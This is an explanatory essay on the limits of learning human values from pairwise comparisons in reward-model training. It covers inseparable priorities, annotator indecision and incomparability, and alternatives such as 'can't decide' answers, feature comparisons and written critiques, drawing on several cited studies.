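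To see the problem this can cause, suppose Alice is the annotator's sister, and the annotator weights equality at 0.9 and family at 0.1. The family priority scores a rule by the share of goods that goes to Alice. Giving her either good adds 0.5 no matter who gets the other, so this priority is separable. In each comparison the egalitarian evidence cancels out, leaving a gap of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in Alice's favour.

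If the annotator is sensitive enough that this gap equals 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, they choose Alice 73% of the time. Someone who cared only about family would have a gap of 0.5, and would also choose Alice 73% of the time if they were a tenth as sensitive. The learner cannot distinguish these two people. It gives Alice the higher score in both cases, and so allocates both goods to her.

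| Rule | Equality | Family | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA (the learned rule) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| AB or BA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned rule scores 0.10 for the annotator, while the best available rule scores 0.95, so the loss is 0.85. The worst rule, BB, would lose 0.95. (The main text of Flanigan and Si's paper gives the worst loss as 1 − ε for a family weight of ε, which would be 0.90 here, but their definitions and appendix give 1 − ε/2.) With a family weight of 0.01, the learned rule loses 0.985, and the worst possible loss is 0.995. So the more the annotator cares about equality, the closer the learned rule is to the worst one available.

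### When the answers are misleading

The evidence cancels exactly in this example because Alice and Bob are in identical positions. Flanigan and Si prove that in a similar problem with three or more recipients, every comparison still has some backgrounds that favour one option and some that favour the other, but their effects need not cancel. When they don't, the answers contain some trace of the value, which a learner can misread.

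Suppose the annotator's only priority is that Alice should get 55% of the goods and Bob 45%. The score falls with the squared distance from each target. If *p* is Alice's share, Bob's share is 1 − *p*, so both distances are the same and

$$u(F) = -2\,(p - 0.55)^2$$

An even split scores −0.005, giving everything to Alice scores −0.405, and giving everything to Bob scores −0.605. With only two goods to hand out, an even split comes closest to the rule's targets.

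If Bob gets the other good, giving this one to Alice improves the score by 0.60, from −0.605 to −0.005. If Alice gets the other good, giving her this one too lowers the score by 0.40, from −0.005 to −0.405. On average, giving this good to Alice improves the score by (0.60 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.10. The same calculation applies to the second good, so the annotator favours Alice for each good and the learner gives her both.

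A Bradley–Terry score would fit these answers perfectly, because someone who simply wanted Alice to have as much as possible would give the same ones. More data would not reveal the mistake. Flanigan and Si note that in other cases, inseparable priorities can produce cycles or other patterns that no single score fits. Those patterns would at least alert developers to a problem.

Unlike in the egalitarian example, the comparisons contain information about the annotator's value. A learner could interpret them correctly if it were told in advance that the annotator wanted proportional shares, which is one reason Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities directly.

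### What annotators assume about the other cases

Both examples assume that the annotator gives every background rule equal weight. That might be reasonable for someone with no idea how the rule behaves elsewhere, but people usually have some idea. Suppose the annotator with the sister thinks there is a probability *q* that Bob will get the other good, and averages the gaps accordingly. Equality then adds *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 to Alice's side, and the total gap in her favour is

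$$0.9\,(2q - 1) + 0.05$$

The egalitarian part disappears only when *q* is exactly 50%. If *q* is below about 47%, the total is negative, so an annotator who thinks Alice has even a 53% chance of getting the other good will tend to give this one to Bob, even though Alice is family. Because the concern for equality affects these answers, the proof that it cannot be identified no longer applies.

However, the learner may still get the wrong rule. Suppose the annotator knows that the current rule is AA and is asked about each good separately. They choose Bob for the first good because Alice already has the second, and Bob for the second because Alice already has the first. A learner that fits both answers arrives at BB, which scores 0, the worst of the four rules.

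Each answer made sense as the only change to the current rule, but the learner made both changes at once. Developers could avoid this by changing one case, telling the annotator the new rule, and asking again. The rule would then go from AA to BA and stay there. Ordinary reward-model training instead fits a large batch of comparisons together, without telling annotators how their earlier answers changed the model.

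Hiring experiments give some idea of what people assume. In *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020) asked 500 people to imagine recruiting for a technology company with five open roles. Each role had three candidates, at least two of them men. Some participants filled a single role and others filled all five. The candidates were the same, but participants chose a woman 7.4% of the time when filling one role and 18.0% when filling five.

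The effect also appeared when the choice had consequences. In one experiment, participants picked graduate students for a real business competition and earned a bonus if their pick's team won. They chose the only woman available 20.6% of the time when they picked just the team leader and 45.7% when they picked the whole team.

Chang and colleagues then told some participants that the company strongly valued diversity.

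| | Women chosen when filling one role | Women chosen when filling several roles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about diversity | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Told that the company values diversity | 36.5% | 37.1% |

The statement more than doubled the share of women in single choices and removed the difference between filling one role and filling several. Participants presumably assumed that a technology company employs mostly men. If they had given every possible workforce equal weight, they would have had little or no reason to add a woman, since a company can also have too few men. A supplementary experiment fits this explanation. When participants learned that 48% of the organisation's staff were women, they still chose a smaller share of women when filling one role than when filling several. When the figure was 19%, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have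 disappeared.

These results suggest that the assumption behind the non-identification proof often fails when people know something about the wider situation. But they also show that a value about groups can be nearly absent from single choices simply because people don't think of it. Participants who filled one role rated how much they had considered diversity at 3.32 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.03 for those who filled several.

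Even when the value does affect single choices, a learner can misinterpret it. A reward model trained on choices by participants who had heard that the company valued diversity would learn to score female candidates higher. Those choices would not show that this preference should fade as the workforce approaches balance, or reverse in a company with few men. The model could therefore favor women whatever the workforce's makeup, which is the same mistake as giving Alice everything because the annotator wanted her to have 55%.

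### Comparing whole rules

The most direct remedy is to ask about rules instead of cases. Asked to choose between AB and AA, the annotator with the sister would compare scores of 0.95 and 0.10 and probably choose AB. Let *w* be the weight on equality, with the rest on family. AB then scores (1 + *w*)/2, AA scores 1 − *w*, and BB scores 0. The gaps for two comparisons between rules are

$$U(AB) - U(AA) = \frac{3w - 1}{2}, \qquad U(AA) - U(BB) = 1 - w$$

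An annotator who reliably prefers AB to AA must therefore give equality a weight of more than a third. The ratio between the two gaps depends only on *w* and rises with it. If the annotator's choices follow these scores, enough answers to these two questions would be sufficient to determine *w* exactly. No number of questions about single goods could do this if the annotator gave all backgrounds equal weight.

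Two goods are easy to survey, but 20 cases with two options each allow more than a million rules. Nobody could read a complete rule for a language model, because it would have to list a response to every possible prompt. In practice, people would have to judge a description of what each rule tends to do.

People are at least willing to answer such questions. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues (2023) asked participants online to choose between policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients. The choices varied a great deal, and the study found no statistically significant effect of the side of the screen on which the recommended policy appeared. This is some evidence that participants were not clicking carelessly, but it does not establish that people foresee what a policy will do. The answers also depend on how the policies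 are described. If a description gives the total number of lives saved but not whose, a concern for equal treatment cannot affect the choice.

### Comparing several cases at once

A more practical option is to compare small batches. In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models on comparisons between groups of outputs for the same prompt. Their example is a request for a picture of a software engineer. Someone may have no preference between a picture of a woman and a picture of a man, but still prefer a mixed set of six pictures to six pictures of men.

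The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with 40 occupations for training and another 10 for evaluation. For each occupation, the winning group had six images that covered two genders and three races, and the losing images came from the original model. The measure of diversity was the probability that two randomly drawn images show people of different genders, which is at most 0.5.

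| Training | Gender diversity |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 |
| Imitating the winning images | 0.318 |
| Comparing single images | 0.283 |
| Comparing groups of six | 0.353 |

Comparing groups worked best, but most of the improvement came from simply having balanced images to learn from. The advantage of groups was clearer when the team trained a language model to produce random numbers. The original model strongly favoured 7. On 80% or 95% of test prompts, depending on the training method, a model trained on groups spread its choices more evenly than one trained on single numbers.

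For general instruction-following, comparing groups had no real advantage once GPT-4o had labelled the data accurately, so group comparisons seem most useful when values concern the whole group or labels are noisy. In the image and number experiments, the researchers built the groups and decided which should win. The results therefore show that models can learn from such comparisons, but not whether annotators would make them well.

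The method also has a limitation that Flanigan and Si's analysis helps to explain. Wang and colleagues score a group by averaging the scores of its members. Suppose an annotator who wants balance prefers a pair with one picture of a woman and one of a man to a pair with two pictures of men. An average can match this choice only if the woman's picture scores higher than the man's, but then two pictures of women would score higher than the mixed pair. The model therefore learns a preference for women instead of for balance. To prevent this, the data must also include groups that are unbalanced in the other direction, or training must include something else that keeps the model from going past balance, such as a term that rewards imitating the preferred groups.

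### Why one score per case is not enough

Better questions are not enough if the answers must still be reduced to one score per output. Suppose a learner knows that AB and BA are equally good and that AA and BB are unacceptable. If AB is a best rule, giving Alice the first good must score at least as high as giving it to Bob. If BA is also a best rule, the reverse must hold, so the two scores are equal. The same applies to the second good. All four rules therefore have the same total, and the scores do not rule out AA or BB.

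Researchers have proved similar results about reinforcement learning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that certain sets of acceptable behaviours cannot be captured by any Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an example with the same structure as Alice and Bob, in which the only acceptable policies take different actions in two states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the opposite example, "always go in the same direction". If a Markov reward makes going left everywhere and going right everywhere both optimal, it also makes any mixture of the two optimal.

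Despite these results, a score can still produce one of the fair rules. Scoring Alice higher for the first good and Bob higher for the second produces AB. If developers need only one acceptable rule and can work out which one to aim for, a single score is enough. But the score doesn't capture the connection between the cases, so if the first good goes to Bob by mistake, giving him the second still scores higher than giving it to Alice.

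Several scores can preserve that connection. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of rules that do not involve chance. For example, one score could count Alice's goods and another Bob's, and a rule would be acceptable if both totals were at least 1.

### What this means for language models

Flanigan and Si say their results are relevant wherever pairwise comparisons serve as evidence of human values, including in training language models, because the results concern how much information the comparisons contain, not how hard it is to train a model on them. But they did not test a language model. They simulated indecision in small allocation problems, and their worked examples have two cases, while an assistant handles millions.

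Much of what annotators judge is probably separable. Factual errors and dangerous instructions make a response worse regardless of what the assistant tells other people. Inseparable values include treating similar users alike, being even-handed between political parties, and not writing the same story for everyone who asks for one.

Flanigan and Si prove that equal treatment can be perfectly inseparable too. Suppose a man and a woman send the assistant poems of the same quality. An annotator sees only the man's poem and gives equal weight to the woman getting a gentle reply or a blunt one. Equal treatment then gives the annotator no reason to choose either reply for the man.

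Often this does no harm. If the annotators' other values favour gentleness for both poems, the model learns to be gentle with both and treats them equally without having learned to value equal treatment. But a slight bias that annotators do not notice can cause harm. Suppose they give equal treatment a weight of 0.9 and give a weight of 0.1 to being blunter with men and gentler with women. The arithmetic is the same as for the annotator with the sister. The learned rule is blunt with the man and gentle with the woman and scores 0.10, while treating both alike would score 0.95.

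This problem would be fairly easy to fix. Developers could show annotators the two poems together and ask them to choose a pair of replies, since many annotators would then notice the difference. Values about overall shares need larger batches, because nobody could tell from two conversations whether an assistant is even-handed between political parties.

Language models also differ from Flanigan and Si's decision rules because they choose their responses partly at random. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, π<sub>0</sub>, affects how often each response appears. For a penalty of strength β, the policy that best balances it against the score is

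$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to choose Alice or Bob, and the reward model scores Alice 1 point higher. The trained model then chooses Alice 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore makes the outcomes in the examples less extreme.

The penalty can also preserve existing biases. If two responses have the same score, the trained model produces them in the same ratio as the starting model did. Suppose annotators have no preference between a story about a male engineer and one about a female engineer, and the starting model writes about men nine times out of ten. Training on their comparisons will leave that ratio unchanged, even if every annotator would have objected after reading ten of the model's stories in a row.

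Someone who thinks comparisons are enough could reply that the model has already learned from text that people value equal treatment. This is a good answer to the non-identification result, because if the comparisons cannot show whether annotators value equality, a learner that starts with a sensible estimate of the odds that they do will keep that estimate. But that knowledge comes from the text, not the comparisons, and the reward model still has to apply it while scoring one conversation at a time. It can treat people equally by giving the same reply the same score whether the poet is a man or a woman. To even out benefits across users, it would also need information about what other users had received, which a single conversation does not contain.

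## Whether a forced choice reports a value

Annotators who have to pick a winner will pick one even if they think neither response is better. Some have no settled view about the two responses. Others hold values that favour different responses and cannot rank them. Either way, their choice looks the same in the data as a confident judgement.

### Answers without a settled view

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that something similar happens when annotators judge AI responses. They distinguish four types of answer, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. In each example, one annotator scored the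 same exchange more than once.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view at all | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever came to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
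| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not yet a firm one | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 |

Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about the annotator's values, because each score reflects a consideration the annotator takes seriously. For example, the reply about Kanye West could seem balanced to an annotator one day and evasive the next.

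Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. Developers can check whether an annotator gives the same answer when an item is repeated, when it is reworded, and when its two responses swap places, and whether the annotator's answers fit together across items that involve the same value. None of these tests would catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developers meant "supportive", because that annotator is consistent.

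In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These counts don't show how common each type is, because the analysis covered only inconsistent answers. Eighteen of the non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, which matter little for learning values. Of the four cases that raised ethical or political questions, three were constructed preferences.

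The wording of a request also affects how people rate it. PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated how harmful requests are, includes pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. An annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

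The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators was also more lenient, rating requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half. In simulated panels of five, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

The paper's abstract presents the 13.2 points as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, but the analysis gives it as the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In the appendix, 17 requests changed label when only consistent annotators voted, and 11 changed when only inconsistent annotators voted. The 18.6% may include both. The paper counts annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with their ratings in general. Someone who carefully separated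 mild requests from severe ones on the same theme could therefore count as inconsistent.

More importantly, all these data are ratings of single items, not pairwise comparisons. An annotator who scores two replies 90 and 60 on Monday and 70 and 40 on Thursday has lowered both ratings by 20 points but would still pick the same reply. If the original scores had been 62 and 60, a much smaller change could have reversed the choice. The ratings therefore support the claim that people answer without settled views, but they don't show how often a forced choice would change. The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives more direct evidence of that because its participants chose between pairs of responses.

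### How a second option changes a judgement

Unlike a rating of a single response, a comparison gives the annotator another response to judge against. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that seeing two options together can reverse a preference. In one study, people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Most people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another number to compare it with, but they can recognize a torn cover as a flaw without seeing another dictionary.

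An annotator who saw only the gentle reply to the garden poem might similarly not notice that it doesn't mention the rhymes, though the omission is obvious beside the blunt reply. The blunt reply might seem civil alone but harsh beside the gentle one. Comparing the two probably helps developers learn which reply is more accurate, but it may mislead them about how the user will feel, because the user will see only one reply.

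When language models act as annotators, pairwise comparison has both helped and hurt their judgments. In *MENLO* (2025), models used a detailed five-point scale to grade how much responses in 47 languages sounded like a native speaker's. Although the scale didn't require a comparison, the models graded more reliably when they saw two responses side by side, and this helped more than showing them graded examples. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that pairwise comparison amplified model judges' biases. Neither result shows how people would respond.

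*Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) found that both people and models chose less consistently when the responses were very similar. It proposes generating several responses to a prompt from each of two models, then measuring how distinct the two sets are. Developers could then have annotators focus on prompts where the responses differ enough to compare. That should remove many non-attitudes, but very different replies can still be hard to rank.

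### Values that conflict

Suppose the garden poem's author wants honest criticism but has nearly given up writing after several rejections. The blunt reply is more honest, the gentle reply is kinder, and an annotator thinks neither is better overall. That doesn't mean the two are equally good. If they were exactly equal, fixing a small typo in the gentle reply would make it better than the blunt one. Yet many people would find the choice just as hard after the fix.

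Philosophers often call such options incomparable. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Ruth Chang (2025) argues that many of them are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par have very different qualities and each is better in some respects, but they are in the same range overall, like two essays with different strengths that both deserve a B.

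Chang holds that a comparison always depends on what matters in the choice. The blunt reply may be better as a lesson in writing verse, the gentle one may be better as comfort before a funeral, and the two may be on a par as feedback to a discouraged poet. Developers could ask annotators to compare replies under a stated overall consideration, instead of just asking which is better. This would settle some hard choices and show that others remain hard even when the consideration is clear.

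One objection is that annotators who struggle to choose simply don't know which reply is better, or that "better" is vague. Chang replies that you can taste two teas, know how each tastes to you, and still think that neither tastes better and that they aren't equally good. As for vagueness, a coin toss may be a fair way to settle whether a word applies in a borderline case, but not whether a child should go into foster care. The tea example is less convincing if people can be unsure of their own preferences. That uncertainty would also explain why a typing error makes no difference.

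Whichever explanation is right, a single score for each reply cannot reproduce the pattern. Suppose annotators split evenly between the blunt reply and each of the two gentle ones, the original and the corrected, but 95% prefer the corrected version to the original. The even splits require all three replies to have the same score, but the 95% preference requires the corrected version to score about 3 points above the original. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts the blunt reply midway between the other two, about 0.66 points from each. It then predicts that the blunt reply beats the original 66% of the time and loses to the corrected version 66% of the time, although the annotators have neither preference.

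Chang proposes that AI systems flag hard cases and return them to people. In one example, a hiring committee has two candidates on a par, one who is more productive and one who would be a more creative colleague. If the committee decides to stand behind productivity, the system should give productivity just enough extra weight to put the first candidate ahead. If the committee picks the first candidate without taking a stand, the system should continue to treat the two as on a par. The pairwise label would be the same in both cases. The proposal depends partly on Chang's controversial claim that committing to an option can give it value it didn't have before, but the distinction between taking a stand and merely picking is useful even without that claim.

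### Repeated choices about kidneys

Much of the evidence on hard moral comparisons comes from studies of who should receive a donated kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should get the only kidney. The patients differed in traits such as the years of life they would gain, their dependants and their time on the waiting list. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed responses from 52 people who each answered at least 300 questions, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

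People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will still give different answers to two showings of the pair 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

On the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain those departures. On one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. On the contested pairs, people's choices were less stable when the model gave the two patients similar scores.

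Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

They then trained a separate Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices and tested it on choices left out of training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and overall pattern of choices were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. When trained on a single session, the models for the unstable group usually became less accurate over time.

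Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case developers should give more weight to their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, even when researchers follow the same person over time.

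People also sound undecided when they explain such choices. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of the interviews. Eight participants showed these signs on at least two comparisons. One participant, who had to choose between a patient who had a dependant and would gain 10 years and a patient who had no dependants and would gain 20, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

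The interviews show that people can notice and describe a conflict that their recorded choice would hide, but they don't show how common indecision is. The interviewers expected all three comparisons to be difficult and encouraged people to reason aloud. The signs of indecision also included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. And choices between chatbot replies are usually less serious than those in the interviews.

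### What forced answers do to the learned weights

Flanigan and Si model indecision by adding up the evidence for each option separately. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> be the weighted evidence from the priorities that favour A, and *s*<sub>B</sub> the evidence from those that favour B. Then

$$v = s_A + s_B, \qquad d = s_A - s_B$$

An annotator is indifferent if the total evidence, *v*, is below a threshold, and conflicted if *v* reaches the threshold but the difference, *d*, is small compared with *v*. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and *d* counts as small when it is less than a quarter of *v*. If the evidence is 0.32 for the gentle reply, from kindness, and 0.30 for the blunt one, from honesty, the annotator is conflicted. If the amounts are 0.03 and 0.01, the annotator is indifferent. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same choices in both cases because it uses only *d*, which is 0.02 each time.

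The researchers used these thresholds to simulate people who had to choose even when undecided. Each question offered two possible recipients of some good, described by five features, and each simulated person gave every feature a weight. These values were all separable, so any errors came only from indecision. The learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model and picked informative questions. When people answered as that model assumes, even when undecided, the learner recovered the weights almost exactly. The researchers then tried three other ways of answering when undecided, each with 40 sets of weights.

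| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority that clearly favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks whoever is more like them | 2.6% | 39% |

The available value is the gap between the best and worst choices. The average loss is the share of this value that the learned rule gives up over typical decisions. The worst-case loss is the largest loss on any possible decision, as a share of the largest gap. The learned weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error.

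The weights were wrong in predictable ways. For people who followed their most important priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. For people who favoured recipients like themselves, the weights were skewed towards their own features in 35 of 40. These errors usually matter little, since moderately wrong weights still tend to lead to a good option. They matter much more in the rare decision where the options differ sharply on the features with the wrong weights. A reward model's average test score could fail to reveal such cases.

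### When noise averages out

One reply is that reward models train on tens of thousands of comparisons, so random answers should cancel out. This is partly right. Suppose annotators flip a coin on a fraction *f* of their judgements, whatever the options, and otherwise prefer A at a rate of *ω*. A's recorded win rate is then

$$(1-f)\,\omega + \frac{f}{2}$$

If *ω* is above 50%, the recorded rate is too, so enough data will still show which response people prefer. But the gap between the fitted scores shrinks. For example, a response that is 2 points better should win 88% of the time, but if 30% of the judgements are coin flips, it wins 77% of the time and the fitted gap is about 1.2 points. More data would only measure the smaller gap more precisely.

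Shrinking all the score gaps equally might do little harm, but the kidney studies suggest that people waver most when important considerations conflict. If annotators of AI responses do the same, the gaps will shrink most on those prompts. Smaller gaps are less able to outweigh RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model, so training will change the language model least in some of the cases where people care most about the answer.

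This also explains why fair coin flips caused errors in the simulation. Suppose the evidence is 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, which counts as a conflict under the thresholds above. With the noise level Flanigan and Si used, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. A person who flips a coin chooses A 50% of the time, which the learner wrongly treats as evidence that the two sides weigh the same.

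Random answers average out fully only if people have settled preferences and the learner correctly models how their answers vary around those preferences. Habits that annotators share don't average out, so if undecided annotators tend to pick the longer reply, adding annotators will make the preference for length look more certain.

A defender could respond with a better model of noise, such as one that estimates each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that developers should treat the types of answer differently, discarding non-attitudes but perhaps asking a clearer question when a preference is constructed. That seems right in principle, though they leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

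### Letting people say they cannot decide

Another option is to let people report that they are undecided, which can give a learner more information than a forced choice. Suppose an annotator gives kindness a weight of *w* and honesty a weight of 1 − *w*, and compares two replies, one of which is kinder by exactly as much as the other is more honest. Leaving noise aside, a forced choice of the kinder reply shows only that *w* is above 0.5, which leaves half the possible range. If the annotator says they can't decide, and does so whenever the weighted evidence for the two replies differs by less than a quarter of its total, *w* must lie between 0.375 and 0.625, which is a quarter of the range.

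In Flanigan and Si's simulations, using reports of indecision made the learned weights much more accurate. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports needed about 25 questions to bring its total error in the weights below 0.05 (the maximum is 2). A learner that used only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A learner that discarded the undecided answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, had the largest error, 0.34.

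Having people distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button might be enough to learn the weights. Developers who want to know which prompts are morally difficult and which are trivial would still need separate answers for the two.

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, but real people might press the button to avoid the effort of deciding, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Developers could check for this by repeating some questions, since annotators who are really torn should often say so again. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of annotation. The learner also chose its own questions, so the gains could be smaller for reward models, whose developers often collect comparisons on whatever prompts users send. And when people were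 undecided about most questions, the learner learned more from forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

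## Asking people for their reasons and values

A "can't decide" button gives annotators one more possible answer. Other methods collect much more information from them, such as which features of a response they liked, why they chose it, what they value, or how they think an assistant should behave overall.

### Comparing one feature at a time

The smallest addition is to ask about the parts of each option as well as the whole. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, tried this with mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. People said which of two mushrooms they preferred, then whether they preferred the colour of the first or the second, and so on. The reward model scores each feature separately and adds up the scores. Training minimises

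$$\text{loss} = (1-\beta)\,\text{loss}_{\text{whole}} + \beta\,\text{loss}_{\text{features}}$$

Both terms use the Bradley–Terry loss, one for whole mushrooms and one for single features. Giving them equal weight (β = 0.5) worked best.

A fuller version asks people to describe what mattered to their choice, and treats everything they leave out as irrelevant. Someone who prefers a mushroom for its colour would presumably still prefer it if the two mushrooms swapped weights, so the researchers can add the swapped pair to the data with the same mushroom preferred. If a person leaves out *k* features, one choice gives up to 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 extra pairs. If only one of a mushroom's six features mattered, that is up to 31 extra pairs.

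This inference can go wrong. An annotator who prefers the gentle reply about the garden poem might mention only its tone because both replies are accurate, and it would be wrong to conclude that accuracy never matters. Peng and colleagues guard against this by swapping only the values that appear in the pair. Since both replies are accurate, swapping their accuracy changes nothing. If they assumed instead that an unmentioned feature is irrelevant in general, the reward model would learn to prefer a gentle falsehood to a blunt truth.

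In simulations, feature comparisons and descriptions together produced accurate reward models from fewer pairs than bare comparisons did, especially when only one feature mattered. The same happened with flight preferences that real people had described in their own words, and in a study where 36 people judged mushrooms. In that study, the people who compared every feature took longer and reported more frustration than those who made bare comparisons. The people who also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

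The participants applied scoring rules that the researchers had given them, so the study shows that people can pass on a value this way, but not that they can identify their own. The method also assumes that an option's worth is the sum of the worth of its features, which holists about reasons reject. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, it is also hard to swap single features between texts. For example, no one can move the kindness from one reply to the other without changing anything else.

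### Written reasons and critiques

Written reasons don't require a list of features. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a reason to each comparison in existing datasets. They then trained a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and added a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{pair}} - \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

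Here *e* is the written reason, π is the probability that the model would write it given the prompt and the choice, and γ sets how much the reason counts. The model therefore learns both to imitate each choice and to explain it. Ordinary training needed up to three times as many pairs to perform as well.

However, language models wrote these reasons after being shown which response had won. The reasons therefore contained no new information about the annotator, such as whether they had pictured a funeral. The improvement presumably came from pointing the model towards concepts it already had. That fits better with the view that comparisons are enough, since a language model can supply the missing reasons, than with the view that people must provide them.

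People's reasons could add new information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used them to train reward models that critique both responses before picking one. Developers usually reward such a model only for picking the response that annotators preferred. Because there are only two options, the model can often pick the right one for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

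Wang and colleagues gave the reward model nothing for a wrong pick, 1 point for a right one, and a bonus if its critique also matched the main points of a human's. In one of their examples, the human critic objected that a cheerful message to a friend who had lost a job minimised the friend's pain. A label alone would have recorded only that the other message was better. Most pairs had no human critique, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for those pairs.

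A reward model with 7 billion parameters averaged 63.4% accuracy across seven benchmarks when trained with the bonus, compared with 61.6% for a model trained on the same pairs without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The difference was larger when the team used the two reward models to train language models. AI judges preferred responses from the language model whose reward model was trained with critiques 52% of the time, and responses from the other language model 39% of the time.

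A smaller test suggests that the human critiques contained information that language models lacked. The researchers marked 49 machine-written critiques as sound or flawed. GPT-5 mini agreed with the researchers 49% of the time when it judged the critiques alone, and 86% of the time when it checked them against the main points of the human critiques. The second figure may be too high, because the researchers may have relied on the same human critiques when marking.

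### Estimating values from choices and motives

Those methods use reasons to predict choices. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) instead tried to estimate how each person ranks a set of values. They used a survey in which 1,376 people helped a Dutch municipality plan its energy policy by dividing 100 points among six options. Of these people, 876 explained at least one choice. Annotators had marked the values mentioned in each explanation, and the researchers kept the five most common.

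Their method starts from a table of which values each policy serves. A value's score is the total points a person gave to the policies that serve it. Suppose the table links letting the market decide to cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation, and someone gives that policy 30 points but mentions only leadership when explaining why. The method then subtracts the 30 points from the scores for cost-effectiveness and cooperation, on the assumption that the points had nothing to do with those values.

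| Value | Score from points alone | Score after reading the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

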